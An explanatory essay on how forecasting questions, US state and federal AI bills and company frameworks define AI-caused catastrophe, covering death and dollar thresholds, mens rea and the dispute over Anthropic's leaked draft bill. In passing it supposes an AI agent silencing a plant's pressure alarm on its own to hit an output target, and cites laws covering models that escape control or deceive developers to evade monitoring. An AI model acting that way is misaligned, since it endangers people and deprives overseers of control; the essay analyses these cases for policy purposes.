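# How AI-Caused Catastrophes Are Defined: Severity Thresholds, Intent, Recklessness and Human Orders

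## What a definition of AI-caused catastrophe contains

An AI-caused catastrophe is a large-scale harm, counted in deaths, injuries or money, that came about through an artificial intelligence system in some specified way. No single definition is in general use. People who write forecasting questions, legislators and AI companies differ over how large the harm must be, how much of it must trace back to the AI, and whether the AI, its user or the company that built it must have behaved badly. For example, if a laboratory used an AI model to help design a pathogen and the pathogen escaped, some current definitions could cover the resulting pandemic and others would exclude it. One definition's author was undecided when a reader raised a similar case.

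### One forecasting question, clause by clause

Manifold is a website where people bet, mostly with play money, on questions about the future. Any user can write a question and its resolution criteria, the rules for settling it as yes or no. A user called Scrooge McDuck wrote eight questions about AI that differ only in the number of deaths, which rises in tenfold steps from 100 to one billion. A sister series ends in 2029. *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*, one of the eight, is a convenient example because its criteria explain the title almost word by word.

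"Does" means that the AI, rather than some external circumstance, must be the main cause of the deaths. If an earthquake cut off a hospital's power and its AI scheduling system failed along with everything else, the earthquake would be the main cause of the resulting deaths. This test is stricter than those in the American laws and bills described below, which usually require only a material contribution, meaning a causal part that is more than trivial.

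The word "an" limits the definition to a single disaster. The deaths must share a source, such as a glitch, a misfire or an attack, so deaths from unrelated accidents can't be added together to reach the required number. If the same glitch kills people over several months, all of those deaths count, provided their link to the glitch is credible.

"AI" means any system, or several systems together, that relied on artificial intelligence to make decisions. The question is not limited to chatbots or recent models, so software that steers cars or sets drug doses would qualify. The statutes are much narrower and mostly cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. They usually set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training.

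The hard clause is "disaster", which requires the AI to have done something that "most smart people would say is malicious, reckless, or poor judgement". Deaths do not count if the AI was correctly following the orders of a human "who we agree was authorized to give those orders". For example, if a military drone hits the target its commander chose, the deaths are excluded, however many there are. The clause gives no list of acts to check against, so judgements of both the AI's behaviour and the human's authority depend on agreement among onlookers.

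The remaining words determine which deaths count and when the question resolves. "Kill" excludes people who were injured or poisoned but survived. "At least" includes deaths still under way, such as those from a poisoned atmosphere, at the best available estimate. "Before 2040" means the question resolves Yes whenever there is a consensus that a large enough disaster has happened, and No in January 2040 if there hasn't been one. The last two rules don't clearly cover deaths after the deadline. If a disaster in 2039 had killed six million people by the new year and looked certain to kill another six million by 2045, it is unclear whether the later deaths would count towards the ten-million threshold.

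The post *The curve of AI death* explains the reason for having a ladder of thresholds. Manifold has many markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity, but their prices are not very informative. People who bet yes can't collect if they are right, because they will be dead. People who bet no can collect, but only after years in which the same stake could have earned more elsewhere. The prices are therefore closer to opinion poll results than to market prices. A disaster that kills ten thousand people would leave nearly everyone alive to collect their winnings and to dispute whether the event met the threshold.

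A series of severity thresholds also shows how quickly probability falls as the death toll rises. Plagues, wars and financial crashes tend to follow a power law: small ones are common, huge ones are rare, and the worst are disproportionately worse than the middling ones. The author expects deaths from AI to follow a similar curve, perhaps a spikier one. Others expect something close to all or nothing, in which self-driving cars kill a few people and then, a few years later, AI kills everyone. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in deaths should cut the probability by a roughly constant factor, at least once the probabilities are small. Under the all-or-nothing view, the highest thresholds should have nearly equal probabilities, since a disaster big enough to kill a hundred thousand people would probably go on to kill everyone.

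The ladder still has a settlement problem at its top. On a related Manifold question, *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction likely, commented that in most of the ways this could happen, AI kills everyone. The question can pay out only in the narrower case in which half a billion people die "without disrupting Manifold settlement". The same problem applies to the rungs at a hundred million and a billion deaths. A bet on 2040 also ties up a stake for as long on the bottom rung as on the top one, unless a disaster settles it sooner.

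### Who else writes definitions, and what for

A forecasting question needs criteria that strangers will apply the same way after the event. Where that looks impossible, a forecaster can leave the question undecided, which a court cannot do. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* excludes an AI that people merely used as a tool, as they use Photoshop, and includes a campaign that people started but an AI largely led. For anything in between, the author promised to resolve the question as N/A, which cancels the bets. Some questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site without betting, instead require a malfunction, in which the AI behaves in a way its operators did not expect.

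When a risk or event meets a statute's definition, someone has to publish a document, report to an agency, hold back a product or answer a lawsuit. Many of these duties must apply before anyone is hurt, so several statutes define a *risk*, whereas forecasters define an event. In California's SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute to a harm above a certain size. A model can pose such a risk for years without anyone dying. The law separately uses "critical safety incident" for things that have gone wrong, and gives a developer fifteen days to report one, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

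Loose wording does more harm in a framework for federal oversight than on a betting site. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes one such proposal because its evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions depend on the phrase "severe risk", which it never defines. As a precedent, the critique cites a law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

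Finally, companies want a threshold at which stronger safeguards begin. They usually base it on a model's capabilities because they can test those before release, whereas they can count deaths only after the harm has occurred. SB 53 made this industry practice a legal requirement for large developers. They must publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but they choose those thresholds themselves.

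Five laws and bills supply most of the statutory wordings:

- SB 1047, California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care against "critical harm". Both houses passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.
- SB 53, California. Newsom signed this successor on 29 September 2025. The text, in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), drops the general duty of care in favour of publishing and reporting duties, and its term is "catastrophic risk".
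- The RAISE Act, New York. The legislature passed it in June 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, with a memorandum complaining that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that bring key definitions into line with California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.
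- SB 3444, Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would protect developers from liability for "critical harm" if they met certain conditions. Cutinello, reporting for The Daily Line, called it an initiative of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Senator Bill Cunningham filed it on 4 February 2026, and by the record in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) it went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May.
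- The FRONTIER Act, US Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "catastrophic risk" in words close to SB 53's. In September the bill was still in committee, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus on AI rules.

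Illinois enacted a different law in 2026, the AI Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315), which had its signing ceremony on 6 July. According to Capitol News Illinois, it too requires developers to publish how they identify and assess "catastrophic risk".

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness, negligence

SB 1047 refers to crimes that require "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", and SB 3444 to causing harm "intentionally or recklessly". Like Scrooge McDuck's "malicious, reckless, or poor judgement", these terms describe a mental state, or *mens rea*, meaning what a person intended, knew or ignored when acting. The *Model Penal Code* provides American criminal law with a standard vocabulary for mental states. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed it in 1962 as a template for the states. The Code is not itself law anywhere, but it influenced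 the fault provisions of the twenty-five states reviewed in *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022).

The Code has four mental states, ordered from most to least blameworthy. One example can illustrate all four. A roofer is stripping old slates from a house beside a pavement, and a slate kills a passer-by.

He acted *purposely* if killing the passer-by was his "conscious object". He saw a man he hated, and aimed.

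He acted *knowingly* if he was aware that a death was "practically certain". Suppose he wanted to finish early, so he tipped a whole barrow of slates over the edge at noon, when the pavement was full. He did not want to hit anybody, but he knew that the people below would not all escape.

He acted *recklessly* if he consciously disregarded a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". For example, he might have seen a pedestrian pass every minute or so, understood that a slate might hit one, and thrown the slates anyway to avoid climbing down the ladder. Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in his place. Because the risk must be unjustifiable as well as substantial, the same throw might have been defensible if the roof had been on fire with children under it.

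He acted *negligently* if he never thought about the pavement and should have. The only difference from the reckless case is that he failed to see the risk, and that failure was itself a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take.

SB 1047 uses the phrase *gross negligence*, which the Code does not treat as a separate state. Lawyers elsewhere use it to mean an extreme lack of care, which is close to the Code's negligence because that already requires a gross deviation. Ordinary negligence, the kind that makes people pay damages in a civil suit, is milder. The roofer would be negligent in this sense if he put up a barrier and a warning sign but set the barrier a metre too close to the wall, and a slate bounced over it. If the barrier was in the right place and a freak gust carried the slate across the road, he would not be at fault. He would then be liable only under strict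 liability, which makes a person answer for harm without proof of fault.

Two of the Code's rules affect how such lists work. First, a worse state of mind always satisfies a requirement for a milder one, so a law that accepts negligence also covers recklessness, knowledge and purpose. The mildest state of mind in a list therefore determines how much the list covers. Second, where a criminal statute does not specify a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness.

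The terms in the Manifold question fit this scale unevenly. "Reckless" has a fairly exact legal counterpart, but "malicious" does not. The Code urged legislatures to drop words like "maliciously" because, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* puts it, they have "no fixed meaning". "Poor judgement" sits at or below ordinary negligence, since a decision can be poor without grossly deviating from any standard. Because poor judgement is enough to meet the question's bar for the AI's conduct, that bar is low, much lower than "malicious, reckless" suggests on a quick reading.

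### Whose state of mind

A definition may set conditions on the mental state of any, all or none of three actors: the AI system, the person who gave it instructions, and the developer who built and released it.

In the Model Penal Code, an "act" is a bodily movement, and a "person" is a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association. An AI system has no body and is not a person in this sense, so it cannot commit a crime under the Code. Legislators have got around this by considering whether the AI's conduct would have been a crime if a human had done it. SB 1047, SB 53, SB 3444 and the FRONTIER Act all contain a version of this human-equivalent crime test.

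Suppose an AI agent runs the valves at a chemical plant, and a manager tells it to keep output up over the weekend. The agent silences a pressure alarm that would have slowed production, a tank bursts, and 120 people die. This seems to count as an AI disaster at the 100-death threshold under the Manifold wording, because silencing the alarm was reckless, or at least poor judgement, and nobody had ordered it.

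If the manager instead knows about the alarm and tells the agent to silence it, and she has the authority to give that order, the exception applies. The deaths no longer count, even though the agent did the same thing to the same tank. Manifold's *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* has a similar effect without a clause on authority. It excludes incidents in which the operators knew the risks and ignored them, which nearly amounts to a rule that human recklessness cancels the AI's responsibility.

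In another version of the case, the manager acts as before, but the developer's own tests had shown that the model silences alarms when they interfere with a target, and the developer sold it to chemical plants anyway. This makes no difference to the Manifold question, because its criteria do not mention developers. It could, however, determine whether SB 3444 protects the developer. The first question under that bill is whether there was a critical harm, which in a case like this depends on the AI's conduct. The second, separate question is whether the developer caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly". A developer that did so loses the bill's protection, however many safety documents it has published.

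It is harder to separate a person's role from an AI's when they make the dangerous thing together. A commenter asked Scrooge McDuck whether a pandemic with more than ten million deaths would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the pathogen. McDuck replied that this was undecided and named three considerations. The pandemic would be less of an AI disaster the more easily people could point to a blunder by the laboratory's staff or managers. A poor safety record at the laboratory would also weigh against blaming the AI. The case for counting it would be stronger the more the AI's contribution explained how infectious and deadly the pathogen was. The first two considerations concern human fault, which the published criteria address only in the clause on orders.

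SB 53 covers part of this case. Its list of incidents includes a frontier model "providing expert-level assistance" in the creation or release of a biological weapon, whether the model was malicious, careless or blamelessly following orders. But a research strain that nobody meant to use against anyone, and that escaped through a torn glove, may not count as a weapon.

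## Setting the number of deaths or dollars

If the research strain that escaped through the torn glove infects three technicians and they recover, the harm is too small to be a catastrophe under any definition in use, so nobody needs to decide whether the strain was a weapon. Definitions set the threshold for a catastrophe anywhere from about fifty casualties to a tenth of humanity, which is more than ten million times as many.

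### The thresholds in use

The American laws and bills set thresholds at the low end of the range. The table below lists New York twice because the act the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and its amended replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, use different numbers. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, offered legislators a model bill with a separate figure for injuries. Metaculus has two questions, each about a different size of AI disaster.

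AI companies tend to set higher thresholds in their own safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The companies share no common standard, however. xAI's August 2025 framework used 100 deaths or $1 billion, and Google DeepMind's refers to "severe harm" without giving a number.

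The largest thresholds come from people who study threats to humanity as a whole. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set the threshold for "high-impact" power-seeking by AI systems at a trillion dollars of combined damage. Metaculus's Ragnarök series and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 exercise in which experts and experienced forecasters tried to persuade each other, both use the loss of a tenth of humanity within five years.

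| Threshold | Where it appears | Date and status | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any death or bodily injury, if a model escapes control or someone steals or tampers with its weights | "Critical safety incident" in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | In force in California; from 1 January 2027 in New York | A report to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
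| $500 million, or "mass casualties" | SB 1047, California | Passed August 2024; vetoed September 2024 | A duty to take reasonable care against the harm |
| More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | SB 53, California | Signed 29 September 2025; in force | Duties to assess the risk, publish and report |
| The same | RAISE Act as amended, New York | Signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million |
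| The same | FRONTIER Act, US Congress | Introduced 23 July 2026; in committee in September | Assessment by outside evaluators |
| The same, if the risk is imminent | Anthropic's draft federal bill | Leaked 16 October 2026 | A request to a federal court to block the model |
| 100 or more dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion | RAISE Act as first passed | Passed June 2025; since replaced | A ban on deployment at unreasonable risk, with penalties up to $10 million, then $30 million |
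| 100 dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion | SB 3444, Illinois | Filed February 2026; back in the Assignments committee since 22 May | Protection from liability for developers who meet its conditions |
| 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion | Future of Life Institute's model bill | July 2026; a template | Nothing until a legislature adopts it |
| 100 deaths or $1 billion | Metaculus, lower question | Forecasting question | A Yes |
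| 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | Metaculus, higher question | Forecasting question | A Yes |
| Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Version of April 2025; voluntary | Guides which capabilities the company tracks and safeguards |
| $1 trillion | Carlsmith | 2022; philosophical argument | One premise in a case for existential risk |
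| A tenth of humanity | Ragnarök series; Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2018 and 2022; forecasts | Counts as a global catastrophe |

The four rows at 50 casualties mostly reflect a single decision, since New York, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors and Anthropic all followed California. It is easier to copy a number already in a statute than to defend a new one.

A law with a lower threshold isn't necessarily stricter. The amendments to New York's RAISE Act lowered the casualty threshold by about half, which on its own would bring more risks under the act. But they also removed the ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, so a developer would probably have preferred the amended version.

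The figures may also be hard to change. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered, but the text on AGORA does not require it to do the same for "catastrophic risk". New York's regulator can propose any change to the act in its annual reports, which begin in 2028. Neither state's definition adjusts the billion dollars for inflation, so the financial threshold will fall in real terms while the number of people stays the same.

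### Grading harm without numbers

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, avoids the choice of a number. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) sorts events by the kind of harm they do:

- An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. A near miss belongs here.
- An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment.
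- A *serious AI incident* involves a death, serious harm to health, or a comparably grave version of the other harms.
- An *AI disaster* is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources.

One death is enough for a serious incident. Above that level, the classification depends on how well the place can cope. In the earlier example, a tank burst at a chemical plant and killed 120 people. That might remain a serious incident in a large city with several burns units, but it would be a disaster in a remote town with one small hospital. This definition matches the ordinary use of "disaster" and suits an agency that collects reports from many countries. It would work badly for a betting market, because two honest people could disagree about whether a town had coped. A company would also find it hard to know in advance whether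 the definition covered it.

### What the pairs imply about the value of a death

Most of the definitions pair a number of people with a sum of money. Dividing the money by the number of people gives an implied amount per person, which is $20 million for 50 casualties and $1 billion, $10 million for 100 casualties and $1 billion, and $200 million for Metaculus's 1,000 deaths and $200 billion.

These figures can be compared with the *value of a statistical life*, which US agencies use to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. Agencies infer it from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. The Department of Transportation set the value at $13.7 million for 2024. At that value, 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, which together would prevent one expected death. Other agencies use somewhat different figures.

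California's $20 million per death is about one and a half times the department's official value of $13.7 million, while the $10 million in SB 3444 is about three quarters of it. At the department's value, a billion dollars is equivalent to about 73 deaths. The higher Metaculus question implies a rate nearly fifteen times the department's. SB 1047 implies no rate, because it never defined "mass casualties". At the department's value, its $500 million threshold would be equivalent to about 36 deaths.

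None of the definitions adds deaths and dollars together, so it would be a mistake to read these rates as prices at which one can be traded for the other. Suppose an AI-run cyberattack kills 40 people, injures nobody else and destroys $900 million of property. It falls short of both of California's thresholds, although the total loss is about $1.45 billion at the department's rate. An attack that seriously injures 51 people, kills nobody and damages no property would meet the threshold for deaths and injuries. The department values an injury it classes as "serious" at about a tenth of a death, so the loss in this second case is about $73 million, a twentieth of the loss in the first.

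The Future of Life Institute's bill partly addresses this by counting injuries separately. Its thresholds of 500 serious injuries and $1 billion imply a value of $2 million per injury, fairly close to the department's $1.4 million. A definition could also convert every loss into a single sum, but that would require putting a dollar value on a death, which few legislators would want to vote for.

Because the two thresholds are joined by "or", an event qualifies by reaching whichever is easier. In rich countries that is usually the dollar threshold. The US weather agency, NOAA, counted 27 weather and climate disasters in 2024 that each cost at least $1 billion. They killed at least 568 people and cost about $183 billion in total, or roughly $320 million per death. If 568 is about right, at most eleven of the disasters can have killed more than 50 people, so at least sixteen would have met a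 test of 50 deaths or $1 billion on cost alone. Software failures probably cause even more financial damage per death. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malicious software that spread through company networks in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage, and it is not known to have killed anyone directly.

The higher Metaculus pair's $200 million per death looks absurd as a value of life, but it makes more sense as a ratio between thresholds. It is fairly near the ratio of property damage to deaths in American weather disasters, so either threshold has a reasonable chance of being met first. At $20 million or $10 million per casualty, the dollar threshold will usually be met first, provided the definition counts the losses involved. Biological weapons are the obvious exception, since a pathogen could kill thousands before anyone had added up the costs.

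The conversion stops being useful for the highest thresholds in the table. At the department's rate of $13.7 million per death, a trillion dollars is equivalent to about 73,000 deaths. The deaths of a tenth of humanity, around 830 million people, are equivalent to roughly a century of the world's present output. The definitions with these thresholds use only deaths or only dollars, and a second measure would add nothing.

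### Harm that has happened and harm that might

Most forecasting questions apply their death or dollar thresholds to an event, while SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act apply theirs to a "material" risk of one. The RAISE Act as first passed combined the two approaches by defining "critical harm" as an event and prohibiting deployment that would create an "unreasonable risk" of it.

A threshold on risk needs two numbers, one for the size of the harm and another for its probability. These laws give a number only for the harm and describe the probability with an adjective, such as California's "material". As a result, a law can cover a less dangerous model and exclude a more dangerous one. Suppose one model has a 40% chance of causing an accident that kills 40 people, and another has a 1% chance of causing one that kills 60. The expected deaths are 16 for the first model and 0.6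 for the second. The first falls outside California's definition because 40 deaths are too few, while the second falls inside it if a court considers a 1% chance material.

Legislators wrote these laws for very large harms. One reason to accept a threshold of 50 deaths is the hope that a developer looking for ways a model could kill 51 people will also find the ways it could kill 51,000. That seems right for pandemics and attacks on power grids, because whatever could kill dozens could often kill many more. It is less convincing for a model that runs machinery, where the worst case may be the death of everyone in a full factory.

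Companies assess risk by testing a model's capabilities, such as whether it can help a novice make a pathogen, and estimating what someone could do with those capabilities. The error in any such estimate is much larger than the difference between 50 and 100 deaths, so choosing one threshold over the other is unlikely to change the assessment. After an event has happened, however, that choice could decide a lawsuit.

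### Why different duties call for different numbers

A precaution is worth taking, roughly, when the probability of the harm multiplied by its size exceeds the cost of the precaution. The smallest harm worth acting on is therefore the cost divided by the probability. Since a report costs far less than withdrawing a product, a single threshold is unlikely to suit both.

Suppose a report takes $100,000 of staff time and has a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing a future accident. It pays for itself if that accident would do at least $10 million of damage, which is less than the official value of one life. A reporting threshold should therefore be very low, so that it covers warning signs that come before any deaths. American laws set it low for some events. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a developer must report even a single injury if a model has escaped control. It must also report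 when a model deceives the developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The first version of the RAISE Act also covered stolen model weights and critical failures of technical controls, if they were evidence of increased risk.

Blocking a model costs more. If a month off the market would cost the developer and its customers $500 million, and the chance of disaster is 10%, the harm has to reach $5 billion, or about 365 deaths, before the block is worthwhile. If disaster is almost certain, $500 million, or about 36 deaths, would be enough. The more certain the danger must be before a law applies, the less reason there is to also require many casualties. A law that requires both an imminent risk and more than fifty casualties probably doesn't need both to prevent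 needless blocking.

The calculation leaves out the fact that some harms can't be undone, which is a reason to act earlier than expected losses suggest. It also leaves out the risk that governments will misuse a power to stop products, or merely threaten to use it, which is a reason to make the power harder to invoke.

Courts apply liability rules after the event, when the size of the harm is known. Ordinary negligence law has no severity threshold, because compensation grows with the damage. A legislature needs a threshold only if it wants to treat the largest cases differently, and the effect of changing that threshold depends on whom the special treatment favours. SB 3444 protects developers, so lowering its threshold from 100 to 50 would extend their protection to smaller disasters. As the bill stands, if 90 people died, nobody else was seriously hurt and the property damage was modest,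 the families could sue under ordinary law, but if 110 died in the same way, the developer could be protected, provided it had met the bill's conditions.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 the general press began covering an argument over one of these numbers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been promoting an "Advanced AI Framework" to legislators since June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* described its central proposal as giving governments the power to stop models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Anthropic's staff turned parts of the framework into a draft federal bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the draft and published it on 16 October.

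Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account of the bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened foreseeable, imminent harm that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and the department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

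The draft uses California's figures, but its test is narrower overall. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires a "material" risk, not an imminent one. It also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and unsupervised conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Politico's summary includes none of these. More importantly, California uses the threshold to decide which risks a company must assess and publicly report its response to, while the draft would use it to limit when the department has this power to intervene.

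The loudest complaint was that the company had fixed an acceptable number of deaths. Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026) made this charge in its headline. Johnstone (2026), in *Anthropic Would Kill 50 Humans To Roll Out The Next AI Model*, argued that the figures showed exactly how much these companies value human life. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that critics said the draft would let technology firms "dictate acceptable body counts".

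The charge is wrong if taken literally, because the threshold concerns predicted casualties and a court could act before anyone died. The petition in Civic Shout's *Tell Congress* opens by asking how many people should have to die, but concedes this point a few lines later. If a developer killed forty people, which is below the threshold, the families could still sue. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, wrote that a threshold for one power "is not a declaration that smaller harms are acceptable". The draft implies a value of $20 million per life, which is higher than the government's own figure, though the comparison may not mean much.

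The petition's better objection is that regulators shouldn't have to forecast a catastrophe of that size before taking preventive action. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not ask for a block even if an evaluator expected a model to kill thirty people next week. The draft would also bar other federal agencies and officials from suspending a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Tech Times UK cautioned that some other legal route might remain, but it would be odd to design an emergency power that relies on one.

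AI safety advocates focused on whether the draft would make dangerous models harder to stop. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to either. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft contained no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make a court order harder to get than under existing law, because it was written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models on catastrophic-risk grounds.

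Hashim judged Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which has standards and licensing for evaluators. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. But Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

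These objections matter more than the number. A judge convinced that a model is about to help someone release a pathogen will rarely ask whether the release would kill 30 people or 60. It is harder to prove that the release is imminent to a judge who does not defer to the evaluator, and lowering the threshold to ten deaths would barely change that. The number would matter more for smaller cyberattacks, such as one on a single hospital.

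Anthropic first defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, gave a fuller reply, which *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. Cimino said that the threshold came directly from California law, that it did not absolve companies of liability, and that it left the government's other tools in place. He added that it was "still probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". He defended the role of the courts on the grounds that the power to halt models is substantial and open to abuse, but he accepted that the bar must not be so high that the power is never used. His firmest commitment was to revise the language on preemption, which is when federal law overrides state law.

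Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who had criticized the draft from the start, was not satisfied. Cimino had compared the court procedure to those for urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replied that officials can weigh harms against benefits for those ordinary dangers, but a mistake with frontier AI may be permanent. He wanted the government to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He objected less strongly to the threshold, which he said had always been a compromise between worried people, who want it lower, and industry, which wants it higher. He thought the complaints about 50 deaths were valid but had been just as valid when California adopted the figure, and that the balance of power between the two sides had since changed.

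Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, returned to the subject on 7 December in a post on X, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) translates in full into Chinese. He wrote that the company should not have packaged the text to look like a complete bill, that the preemption language was too broad, and that he had not read the text because it was never a serious attempt to pass a law. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he also said the team had gone beyond its intended task. He wrote that Anthropic would now support mandatory testing and audits, waiting periods to slow AI's part in building its successors, and blocks on safety grounds, with federal law mainly setting a minimum that states could exceed.

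Amodei still preferred courts to open-ended discretion for an agency. He argued that an agency that can block whatever it likes never has to develop a rigorous process and may approve more than it should, while one that must justify itself to a judge tends to be stricter in practice. This doesn't answer Calvin's complaint, though it may be true of routine approvals, because a court could demand reasons from the department and still have to weigh the harm on both sides. The post does not mention the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Amodei was unsure whether Anthropic would draft legislative text again.

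## Counting one event's losses and the AI's part in causing them

Anyone applying a threshold of 50 or 100 deaths must first decide which deaths belong to the same event, which other losses count, and how large a part the AI must have played in causing them. These choices can matter more than the threshold. If a group of hospitals uses an AI system to set drug doses, and a fault in it kills two patients a week for a year, those 104 deaths could count as one disaster, 104 separate accidents, or a small part of a much larger total.

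### Where one event ends

SB 53 covers only harm "arising from a single incident". The text on AGORA defines twelve terms, including "property" and "deploy", but not "single incident".

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that July, describes an earlier, broader draft that covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". If an AI agent stole $2 million from each of 600 companies over a year, the thefts would fairly clearly be one scheme but less clearly one incident, and a defendant could point out that the legislature removed the words that would have covered them. The committee noted in its September analysis that legislators had narrowed several definitions to address opposition concerns, but it did not explain this change.

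Insurers and their customers have argued for decades over whether related losses count as one occurrence or several, because many policies limit the payout per occurrence. American courts have mostly counted occurrences by their cause, not by the number of victims. Under this approach, a court would probably treat the dosing fault as one incident.

The RAISE Act at first had no such limit. An early New York State Senate print of the bill covered 100 deaths or serious injuries that came about through a weapon or crime-like conduct by a model, however far apart they were.

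Forecasters have drawn the boundary of an event in several other ways. Scrooge McDuck's series on Manifold adds up deaths from the same AI problem, even over several months. *You should forecast the future of AI*, by the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024), invites readers to answer about thirty questions. One of them, which Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI* copies, concerns the deaths or damage that an AI system causes within three days.

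Two more Manifold markets combine deaths on a larger scale. *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* adds together deaths from incidents involving different AI systems if the incidents happen within 365 days. *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* requires "one incident or a clearly linked chain of incidents". Its creator confirmed in a comment that deaths caused by a fleet of self-driving cars would count once they reached 1,000.

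| Rule | What it adds together | The dosing system's 104 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Deaths and serious injuries from a single incident | Pass the threshold in week 26 if the fault is the incident; never pass it if each overdose is |
| Scrooge McDuck's series | Deaths from the same AI problem | Reach the lowest threshold, 100, in week 50 |
| Carlini's question | Deaths within three days | A handful at most |
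| Rogue-AI market | Deaths from all AI systems within 365 days | All could count, towards a threshold of one million |
| 2035 market | Deaths in one incident or a linked chain | All probably count, towards a threshold of 1,000 |

Whether SB 53 covers the event also depends on what the AI did, because the law includes only certain kinds of conduct and a dosing error may not be one of them.

McDuck's rule requires someone to diagnose the fault. If the system had two unrelated faults, one of which killed 60 patients and the other 44, neither would reach 100. Engineers can often find the faulty line in ordinary software, but a trained model may have no such line, so experts could disagree about whether overdoses in children and overdoses in kidney patients have the same source.

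The rogue-AI market avoids this problem by adding all the losses together. Reaching a million deaths in a year would take about 9,600 systems as deadly as this one. But if the hospitals noticed the overdoses in March and kept using the system, the market's exclusion for risks that operators knowingly ignored would probably remove the deaths after March.
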